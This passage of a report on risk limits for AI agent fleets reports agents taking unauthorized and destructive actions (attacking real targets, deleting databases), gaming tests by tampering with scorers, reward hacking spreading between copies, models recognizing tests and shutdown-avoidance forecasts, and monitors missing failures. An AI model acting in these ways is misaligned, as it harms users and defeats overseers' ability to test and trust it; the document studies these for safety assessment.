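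Official reporting might not fill the gap. Under the EU's code for AI providers, companies report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Misbehavior that breaches no security and causes no measurable harm doesn't fit neatly into the code's categories. Airliner crashes are far harder to overlook, so the aviation count was much more reliable.

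A count of laboratory incidents would also reflect different conditions from ordinary use. AISI lists cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and one in its own testing, in which agents asked only to complete a cybersecurity test carried out unauthorized cyber activity. Some attacked real targets outside the test. Developers give these agents hacking tasks that most customers never would, and may change the conditions after an incident. OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing. Incidents also happen in customers' use. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent. Calculating a rate also requires the number of hours other copies ran without doing this, which the OECD entry doesn't give.

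OpenAI's internal monitoring is more useful because it gives a rough exposure of 30 million trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff had deliberately tried to provoke bad behavior. That is about 3 alerts per 100,000 trajectories, though the alerts are warnings rather than accidents. None of the real conversations reached the highest level, which covers serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. If the monitor missed nothing, the 3/*T* rule gives a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁷ per trajectory for that level. For the durations assumed earlier, this is between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ per agent-hour. Even the lower end is about 100 times aviation's limit.

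### Why test results aren't field rates

Tests have a known number of runs, so they give rates. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

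These percentages are useful for comparing models, but we can't use them as accident rates. The scenarios give an agent an opportunity to cheat, and ordinary work may offer such opportunities rarely or often. The results are also per run, and few instances of cheating would be catastrophic. A conversion would have the same form as the FAA's calculation for a fault in service:

accidents per agent-hour = tempting situations per hour × chance of cheating × chance that cheating causes an accident

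Suppose, for illustration, that one instance of cheating in a million causes a catastrophe. A model that cheats in 0.8% of tempting situations would then cause 8 × 10⁻¹² catastrophes per agent-hour if such situations arise once every thousand hours, and 8 × 10⁻⁹ if they arise every hour. The test measures only the 0.8% rate, and only for its own scenarios.

Cheating can also go undetected. AISI uses a language model to find it in test records and treats the results as lower-bound estimates because the model can miss cases. The US standards agency NIST similarly warns that its figures cover only what its current tool detected and are not an absolute rate for any model. Test results understate cheating when the monitor misses cases and overstate it for ordinary use when scenarios are designed to tempt agents, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

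For agents, the derivation therefore fails at its first step. The British regulators started with a total accident rate and the share of accidents that aircraft systems had caused. Finding the equivalent share for agents would mean separating the model's own mistakes from deliberate misuse and poor instructions. Without both numbers, nobody can set a budget by requiring new agents to do no worse than existing ones, so whoever sets the limit has to choose directly how much risk to tolerate.

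### Choosing a tolerable total

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued for making such choices explicit. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be, for example a one in a million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. AI companies were instead using capability thresholds, which required extra safeguards once a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help with a biological attack. Regulators decided which models needed scrutiny based on how much computation was used to train them. Capabilities and training computation are easier to measure than risk, but neither directly shows how likely the harm is.

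A risk threshold set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company can also apply the same threshold to different dangers, so that it doesn't spend heavily on one and neglect another that is just as serious.

The paper also sets out four objections. Risk estimates for advanced AI are unreliable, because incident data is scarce and researchers don't understand well why models fail. AI has so many uses that developers can't foresee all the consequences or fairly be held responsible for them all. A numerical limit rewards companies for producing low estimates. And people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, especially when weighing deaths against scientific or economic benefits.

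Because no accident rate is available for agents, the objection that risk estimates are unreliable is especially serious for them. Disagreement about values is a weaker reason to avoid setting a number, since a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has stated one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that for now they should mainly be used to set capability thresholds.

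A survey of other industries found little agreement on a limit that could be copied. Many regulators accept a one in a million chance of death per year for an individual. But for an event that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year across industries and countries, a factor of 100,000. British rules for transporting dangerous goods treated 10⁻⁶ as acceptable and 10⁻⁴ as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set these levels at 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁹.

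Another possibility is to limit only the risk that AI adds, for instance to the existing risk of cyberattacks. This requires a baseline too, and it isn't clear whether the baseline should include AI systems already in use. If every developer included its competitors' future models in the baseline, each could excuse being reckless by pointing out that the others are.

Companies have since developed more formal procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a section on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable and defines risk tiers in four areas: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A tier describes how serious a danger is, so it can't replace the total that is divided in the British derivation, which has to be a probability or an expected number of events.

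### Dividing the total

With a tolerable total, the rest is arithmetic:

limit for each failure condition = tolerated events ÷ (copies × hours per copy × number of failure conditions)

A million copies running for 180 days, or 4,320 hours, accumulate 4.32 × 10⁹ agent-hours. The next table assumes 100 catastrophic failure conditions, as the British regulators did, but does not yet define which events would count as catastrophic for an agent. The last two rows take the British levels for transporting dangerous goods and apply them to the whole fleet, although those regulators wrote them for a different purpose.

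| Total tolerated | Expected catastrophes in 180 days | Limit for all conditions together, per agent-hour | Limit for each of 100 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation's rate, unchanged | 432 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| One expected catastrophe | 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| A 1% chance of any catastrophe | 0.01 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| A chance of 10⁻⁴ per year | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
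| A chance of 10⁻⁶ per year | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Under aviation's unchanged limit, each failure condition would be expected to occur 4.3 times in six months. If copies fail independently, the chance of at least one occurrence is 99%, which is not "extremely improbable" in the sense of the aviation rule.

The second row is closest to what the limit meant for Lloyd and Tye's fleet of a hundred aircraft. Its limit is 432 times stricter than aviation's because the agents' exposure is 432 times larger than that fleet's ten million hours. But a regulator might reasonably refuse to accept an expected catastrophe every six months, especially if a single catastrophe could harm far more people than an airliner carries. Reducing the chance of any catastrophe to 1% makes the limit another hundred times stricter.

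### Which input matters most

The formula only multiplies and divides, so doubling the number of copies, the time in service or the number of failure conditions halves the limit, as does halving the tolerated total. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table varies one input at a time, over illustrative ranges, starting from the case of one expected catastrophe, where the limit is 2.3 × 10⁻¹².

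| Input | Range | Limit for each condition | Strictest and loosest differ by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in service | 60 to 730 days | 6.9 × 10⁻¹² to 5.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 12 times |
| Failure conditions | 10 to 1,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 100 times |
| Copies running | 10,000 to 100 million | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Tolerated total | One expected catastrophe to a chance of 10⁻⁶ per year | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 million times |

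The tolerated total has the largest effect on the limit, and more data wouldn't settle it because it is a value judgment. The number of copies has the next largest effect. Developers could remove most of the uncertainty about that number by publishing their agents' running hours, which would also help turn incident counts into rates.

The number of failure conditions has a smaller effect in the table, but it may be the hardest input to justify. Unlike an aircraft, a general-purpose agent has no fixed list of functions, because what it does depends on what users ask for and which tools they connect. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung say that a complete model of the ways AI could cause harm is extremely difficult to build, and suggest starting with a few important scenarios. Dividing one expected catastrophe among only four scenarios would give each a limit of 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹, but would leave nothing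 in the budget for scenarios nobody had listed.

A regulator could avoid the division by limiting only the combined rate, at 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per agent-hour in the same example. The US authorities made a similar change for rocket launches when they replaced separate limits of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three. Concorde's regulators found a combined limit impractical for an aircraft with many separate systems. A combined limit may suit agents better if a single set of parameters controls most of what they do, although someone would still have to estimate the combined rate.

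The risk tolerated for each version also accumulates as versions are replaced. An aircraft type may fly for decades, but a developer that replaces its model every 180 days would go through about 67 versions in the 33 years that Lloyd and Tye assumed for their fleet. If each version had a 1% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one over those years would be about 49%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a limit of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per agent-hour for each condition, even if the fleet never grew.

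## Severity classes for AI agents and failures shared by many copies

The previous section gives limits for catastrophic failures of AI agents but doesn't define which failures are catastrophic. Aviation regulators classify a failure condition by its effect on one aircraft and the people near it. AI agents have no natural unit comparable to an aircraft. The same mistake could waste one programmer's afternoon if a single copy made it, or cost an economy billions of dollars if every copy made it on the same day. Severity classes for agents therefore need thresholds of harm and a rule for what counts as one event.

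### Catastrophe in two state laws

California and New York have both put figures on catastrophe. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), covers developers of the most heavily trained AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

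- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 had a threshold of 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

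Both laws give a threshold for the catastrophic class, but neither limits how likely a catastrophe may be. The threshold is much higher than aviation's, which is two deaths. The laws require large developers to publish how they assess and manage the risk, and to report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

The list of conduct leaves out some accidents. Suppose copies of a model misread a routine instruction and deleted $2 billion worth of their users' data. California's definition of property includes intangible property, so the loss could pass the threshold. But accidental deletion isn't one of the listed crimes, and it may not count as a cyberattack or as evading control. Severity classes for failure conditions should depend on the harm alone, as they do in aviation.

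### A severity ladder for agents

Researchers have published several scales for harm from AI. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks was likely to cause by 2030, and gave them a five-level scale covering ten kinds of harm. Financial losses are negligible below $10,000, minor up to $1 million, substantial up to $100 million and severe up to $10 billion, so each limit is 100 times the one before. Catastrophic harm starts at $100 billion or a million deaths. This version has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, but Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* extends the severe level to $100 billion.

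The names of the severity classes don't match those in the laws. An incident that killed 60 people would be "substantial" on the MIT scale and catastrophic under California law. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, uses a scale from negligible to critical that grades near misses together with actual harm. OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates near misses from actual harm, which it divides into AI incidents, serious AI incidents and AI disasters.

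The table below uses MIT's financial bands up to $100 million and the state laws' threshold for catastrophe. It adds an extreme class for events as large as MIT's top level. An event belongs to the highest class it reaches by either deaths or financial loss. The split of deaths between the substantial and severe classes and the values in the last column are illustrative. The last column assumes a fleet of a million copies, a 180-day service life and a limit of 0.01 expected catastrophic events in that time, or about a 1% chance of one. The limit rises tenfold for each tenfold fall in financial loss.

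| Class | Financial loss or property damage | People harmed | Events tolerated in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Under $10,000 | Minor injuries at most | No limit |
| Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Serious injuries but no deaths | 1,000 |
| Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 9 deaths | 10 |
| Severe | $100 million to $1 billion | 10 to 50 deaths | 0.1 |
| Catastrophic | $1 billion to $100 billion | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 0.01 |
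| Extreme | Over $100 billion | More than a million deaths | 0.0001 |

In every row with a limit, the allowed number of events multiplied by the smallest dollar loss in the class is $10 million. If the limits were instead inversely proportional to deaths, the limit for the extreme class would be 5 × 10⁻⁷ events, 200 times stricter than the one in the table, because a million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50.

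Most publicly reported accidents with agents belong near the bottom of the severity scale. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted that many files from one computer. This is negligible unless the files were worth more than $10,000. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. That would be minor if rebuilding the season cost less than $1 million, and substantial if it cost more.

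The best-documented case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which handles bookings and payments for car rental businesses. A programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The loss was probably minor on this scale, partly because the cloud provider, Railway, stepped in. An article in the AI Incident Database (2026) credits Railway with the story's "happy ending". If the data had stayed lost, the same mistake could have been one class higher.

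PocketOS's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, and its interface let a single command erase both without confirmation, so an aircraft designer would not have counted the backups as independent.

Classification is unreliable. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to rate the database's incidents on a scale that MIT's draws on. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of the ratings differed from a human's by one or two levels. On the ladder above, one level changes the tolerated number of events by a factor of 10 or 100.

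### One incident or a million

Suppose a million copies make the same mistake on the same day, and each mistake costs its user $5,000. The total loss is $5 billion, which is a catastrophe if the mistakes count as one event. If they count as a million separate events, each is negligible, and the ladder sets no limit on negligible events. The two state laws refer to a single incident but don't specify which way to count. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made it easier to count the mistakes together.

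Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response by applying them to ten cases. They found that assessing incidents one at a time misses harm that accumulates. At its peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualized or otherwise non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Each image might rate two or three on a five-level scale, while the whole episode would rate four or five. Gomez and colleagues note that SB 53 has no provision for combining incidents. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial companies do require companies to combine related incidents with the same root cause.

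That rule is right for agents too, because all copies of a version share their parameters and can therefore share a root cause. But the severity of a failure then depends on how many copies fail together, which a rate per agent-hour doesn't measure.

### The same average from very different fleets

If a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any day, they will average one failure a day, whether or not their failures are related.

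If the copies fail independently, the number of failures in a day follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, unrelated events. The chance of exactly *n* failures is e⁻¹ ÷ *n*!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. About 37% of days have no failures, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. Ten or more failures happen on about one day in nine million, or about once in 25,000 years.

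If every failure has the same trigger, and that trigger reaches all the copies at once, then all million copies fail on one day in a million and none fail on the other days.

Between these extremes, suppose 1% of each copy's failures come from a trigger that disables the whole fleet. This is the beta-factor model used earlier for aircraft channels, with *β* equal to 0.01. Each copy then has a 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ chance per day of failing alone, and the shared trigger has a 10⁻⁸ chance per day of occurring.

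| | All independent | 1% shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance of ten or more in a day | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that all million fail in a day | Effectively zero | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

All three fleets have the same failure rate per agent-hour, so they would all pass or all fail a limit on that rate. The first two would also have similar service records. Over 180 days, the independent fleet averages 180 failures and the 1% fleet about 178 separate ones, a difference far smaller than the normal variation. The fully shared fleet would probably have no failures in that time.

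A shared trigger might reach only some of the copies, such as those using a particular tool. If shared failures still average 0.01 a day, smaller events must be more frequent. A trigger that reaches 10,000 copies would occur about every 2,700 years, and one that reaches 100 copies would occur about every 27 years. A safety assessment therefore needs the number of copies that each trigger can reach, as well as *β*.

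### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The update made the software try to read a 21st input when it had only 20, so it read invalid memory and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

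The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, not counting Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That is about $640 for each machine that crashed, although the real average was higher because the estimate leaves out everyone else's losses. On the severity scale above, a $640 loss is negligible, but the combined loss is catastrophic.

The crashes were disruptive because they happened at the same time. If such a fault occurred once in ten years, each machine would crash once per 88,000 hours, a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per machine-hour. The rate would be the same if the machines crashed at unrelated times over the ten years, with about 2,300 crashes a day worldwide. Companies already cope with computers that break down that often.

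CrowdStrike said afterwards that it would release such updates in stages. An AI developer can do the same with a new version, so a fault that appears immediately reaches 1% of the copies instead of all. Staged release does not protect against a trigger that arrives later, such as a particular date or a message that many copies read.

### A limit per fleet-hour

An aircraft assessment treats the loss of both hydraulic pumps as a separate failure condition and assigns its severity class by the effect of losing both. A failure shared by many copies of an agent needs the same treatment. The assessor estimates how many copies the trigger can affect, adds up the harm, and assigns a class to the whole event.

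The limit for shared failures also has to be set per fleet-hour, meaning per hour that the fleet is running, however many copies it has. When copies fail independently, ten times as many copies produce ten times as many failures, and a rate per agent-hour accounts for that. A trigger that reaches every copy doesn't occur more often in a larger fleet, but it causes a larger event. The table shows this for a shared mistake that costs $5,000 per copy, with limits calculated from the ladder's tolerated events and 4,320 hours of service.

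| Copies | Harm from one event | Class | Limit per fleet-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50 million | Substantial | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 million | $5 billion | Catastrophic | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 million | $500 billion | Extreme | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Each limit applies to all the shared failure conditions in its class combined, so a fleet with several such conditions would have to divide the limit among them. Failures of single copies would also count toward the ladder's tolerated events, leaving fewer for shared failures.

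These limits are per fleet-hour, so they are much larger numbers than the previous section's limits per agent-hour, even when both allow the same number of events. For a million copies, 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per fleet-hour and 2.3 × 10⁻¹² per agent-hour both allow 0.01 events in 180 days. If the fleet grows to ten million copies, the limit per agent-hour has to become ten times stricter to keep the total at 0.01. The limit per fleet-hour stays the same unless a shared failure, which now affects more copies, moves into a worse severity class.

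A fleet that met its limit could therefore exceed it after the developer adds copies, even if the model doesn't change. Most aircraft faults don't cause this problem, because adding an aircraft doesn't make a crash elsewhere any worse.

### Whether simultaneous harm should count for more

The ladder's limits are proportional to financial harm, so one event with a million victims counts the same as a million events with one victim each. A regulator might consider the single event worse. Aviation has some precedent for this, since its allowed rate may fall faster than the number of deaths rises.

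One way to give larger events more weight is to count an event with *n* victims as *n*^1.2 instead of *n*. The weighted harm then averages 10⁻⁶ × (10⁶)^1.2, or about 16 a day, in the fully shared fleet and about 1.1 a day in the independent fleet. The shared fleet therefore counts as 14 times worse, although both fleets harm the same number of people on average.

One objection to giving shared failures extra weight is that a person who loses a business to an agent's mistake is no better off if everyone else's business survives that day. Extra weight can also lead a regulator to accept more victims. With an exponent of 1.2, an independent fleet averaging almost ten failures a day would count as no worse than the shared fleet, which averages one. Choosing the independent fleet would mean nearly ten times as many victims in the long run, to avoid a single day of mass failure that would probably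 never happen.

That objection is sound if each victim suffers the same harm in both cases, but often that isn't so. Railway could help PocketOS because only one customer needed rescuing. If a million customers had lost their databases that day, most would have waited much longer, and some would have gone out of business. The estimate for the event should include this extra harm, which requires no special weight.

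Independent failures also give a developer the chance to learn. Over 180 days, each fleet has an expected total of 180 failures if nobody intervenes. If the developer can find the fault and fix it immediately after ten failures, the independent fleet's total falls to about ten. The shared fleet's expected total stays at 180, because the first sign of the fault is the failure of every copy. Measured by ordinary expected harm, the shared fleet is then 18 times worse. The FAA had a similar chance to learn from the first 737 MAX crash before the second.

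A regulator whose estimate already includes slower recovery and lost warning has little reason to add a further penalty for most events. The argument for a further penalty is stronger in the extreme class, where an event might do damage that no society could recover from. Nobody can estimate that harm well enough to multiply it by a probability.

### How far different models fail together

Using models from several companies can keep a fault from reaching a whole fleet, but only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public sets of multiple-choice results. One set had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other had answers from 71 models to 14,042.

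For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. In the larger group of models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. As models improve, each may therefore fail less often, but the remaining failures may be more alike.

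Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a tempting wrong answer is a shared cause of failure, like the difficult parts of the problem in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The more important limitation is that Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question, so it can't give a value for *β*. Multiple-choice tests also differ from work in which an agent takes actions.

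The result matters for monitoring because developers often use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to judge other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. A monitor from a different company is less likely to miss the agent's mistakes, but a safety assessment still can't multiply the two failure probabilities as if they were independent.

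Copies of one model should be more alike than any of these pairs. But one copy can fail while others don't, because their tasks differ and a model's output has some randomness. In one of the experiments described next, copies of a single model all faced programming problems with faulty tests, and 7% of the copies cheated.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Copies can also fail together because one influences the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty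 test pass.

The 7% figure comes from agents working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's code. The record labeled a program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheating program labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Those two percentages show how badly the assumption of independence can fail. In a team of four agents that each have a 4% chance of cheating without outside influence, all four would cheat about 2.6 times in a million if they acted independently. But there is a 15% chance that at least one cheats. If the other three see the accepted cheat and each copies it with a probability of 94%, the overall chance that all four cheat is about one in eight, nearly 50,000 times higher.

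Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

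To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbors' unlabeled code from the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 honest agents that always submitted correct code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other 191 that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 agents per network. Where the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

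Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and agents without one cheated 2% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid did not control which neighbors cheated, apart from the planted cheater. Some agents also cheated before any neighbor had, perhaps because they saw honest programs fail.

But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Agents that continued in the same conversation were more likely to cheat again, but the effect nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so resistance may depend on the model version and the setting. All the tasks were programming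 problems, and the cheats harmed nobody.

Failures that spread from copy to copy complicate the limit per fleet-hour. Any copy can start an outbreak, so outbreaks become more frequent as the fleet grows, unlike failures triggered by a date or a faulty update. If each outbreak also reaches a fixed fraction of the fleet, the expected number of individual failures grows with the square of the number of copies, so a fleet ten times larger has a hundred times as many.

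The fixed fraction is a pessimistic assumption, because most copies work for different customers and never see one another's output. Vaid's agents could copy a cheat only because they shared a record. If a developer kept a million copies in separate groups of 256, an outbreak could reach at most 256 of them, and total failures would grow only in proportion to the fleet's size. A shared code library or common memory would connect the groups and remove that protection.

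## What evidence could show that an AI fleet meets its limit

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion failure-free hours, more than any airliner family has flown. An AI developer could log those hours before releasing a model by running a million copies in parallel for 125 days, although at an assumed $1 of computing per agent-hour the test would cost $3 billion.

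### A test larger than the release

AI agents are easy to copy, which simplifies the test but also enlarges the fleet to which its result must apply. If a fleet will run for *H* hours and the developer tolerates *m* expected failures in that time, the limit is *m*/*H* failures per hour. By the 3/*T* rule, the test then needs 3*H*/*m* failure-free hours.

If a million copies are in service for 180 days, tolerating one expected catastrophe means testing for three times as many hours as the fleet will run, which would take a million test copies 540 days. Those test copies would need 148 years if the limit were 0.01 expected catastrophes, because the testing would have to last 300 times the fleet's hours. Lloyd and Tye's hundred aircraft, which would fly ten million hours, also need 300 times their flying hours in testing, or three billion hours.

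Testing a hundred million copies would cut the 148 years to about a year and a half, but only for failures that arise separately in each copy. The limit for triggers that reach every copy at once is set per fleet-hour, and a fleet of any size accumulates one fleet-hour per hour. Showing that such triggers meet the earlier limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per fleet-hour would therefore take 148 years with any number of copies. Testers can try triggers deliberately, for example by setting the copies' clocks forward or sending them suspicious messages, but they can try only the triggers they think of.

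Parallel hours also add little evidence if the copies all do the same work, because failures cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on school arithmetic problems, changing the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about colored balls, 82% of one OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have missed most of the failures, however many copies worked through it.

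Clustered failures can also shorten a test. The researchers used early failures to find the values where failures were concentrated, tested those values more often, and gave each failure less weight to correct for the extra sampling. This took up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision. But the method needs some early failures, and a test for catastrophes may never produce any.

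### Making test hours resemble service hours

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off past conversations after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in the replies. Across three models, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

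The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

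Replaying conversations also helps because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. When GPT-5.2 sorted records of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. On three measures of this awareness, replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the kind of harm being tested for. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared real runs of OpenAI's coding agents with simulated ones. It picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5%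 of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the simulator had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated customer-service tasks in under ten minutes. In the simulation, tools that would change a customer's records return invented responses instead of making the change. This can catch an agent that calls the wrong tool, but it can't show what damage the call would do, however convincing the response is.

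Someone also has to notice the failures. If a monitor catches only half of them, the required test grows from three billion hours to six billion, and if it always misses one kind of failure, no amount of testing will reveal that kind. At one false alarm per 10,000 agent-hours, a test of three billion hours would also leave people with 300,000 false alarms to check.

The count restarts with each new version. A 125-day test is more than two-thirds as long as a version's assumed 180 days in service. As with Waymo's software updates, experience with the old version is evidence about the new one only if the two behave similarly.

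### Forecasting from the worst test results

A model's answers can contain information about rare failures even when none of them is a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability *p* that a query would produce a harmful answer if someone asked it repeatedly. They converted each probability to a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

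The forecast uses the ten highest scores in the test. It plots each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher, fits a straight line, and extends the line to the number of queries expected after release.

As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose one query in 100 has a *p* of at least 0.06%, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 1.1%. These values of *p* have scores of −2 and −1.5, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the highest expected score. The line then predicts that the worst query in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer 6.6% of the time, the worst in 100,000 19% of the time, and the worst in a million 37% of the time.

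Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these experiments, *p* was the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes less computation to find than the probability of any harmful answer. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 0.05 in the predicted probability.

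According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the forecast assumes that the line stays straight up to deployment scale and that the test includes the kinds of queries that will cause the worst results. If a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the others, and the forecast can be far too low.

They found this problem with real prompts. Their forecast of the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

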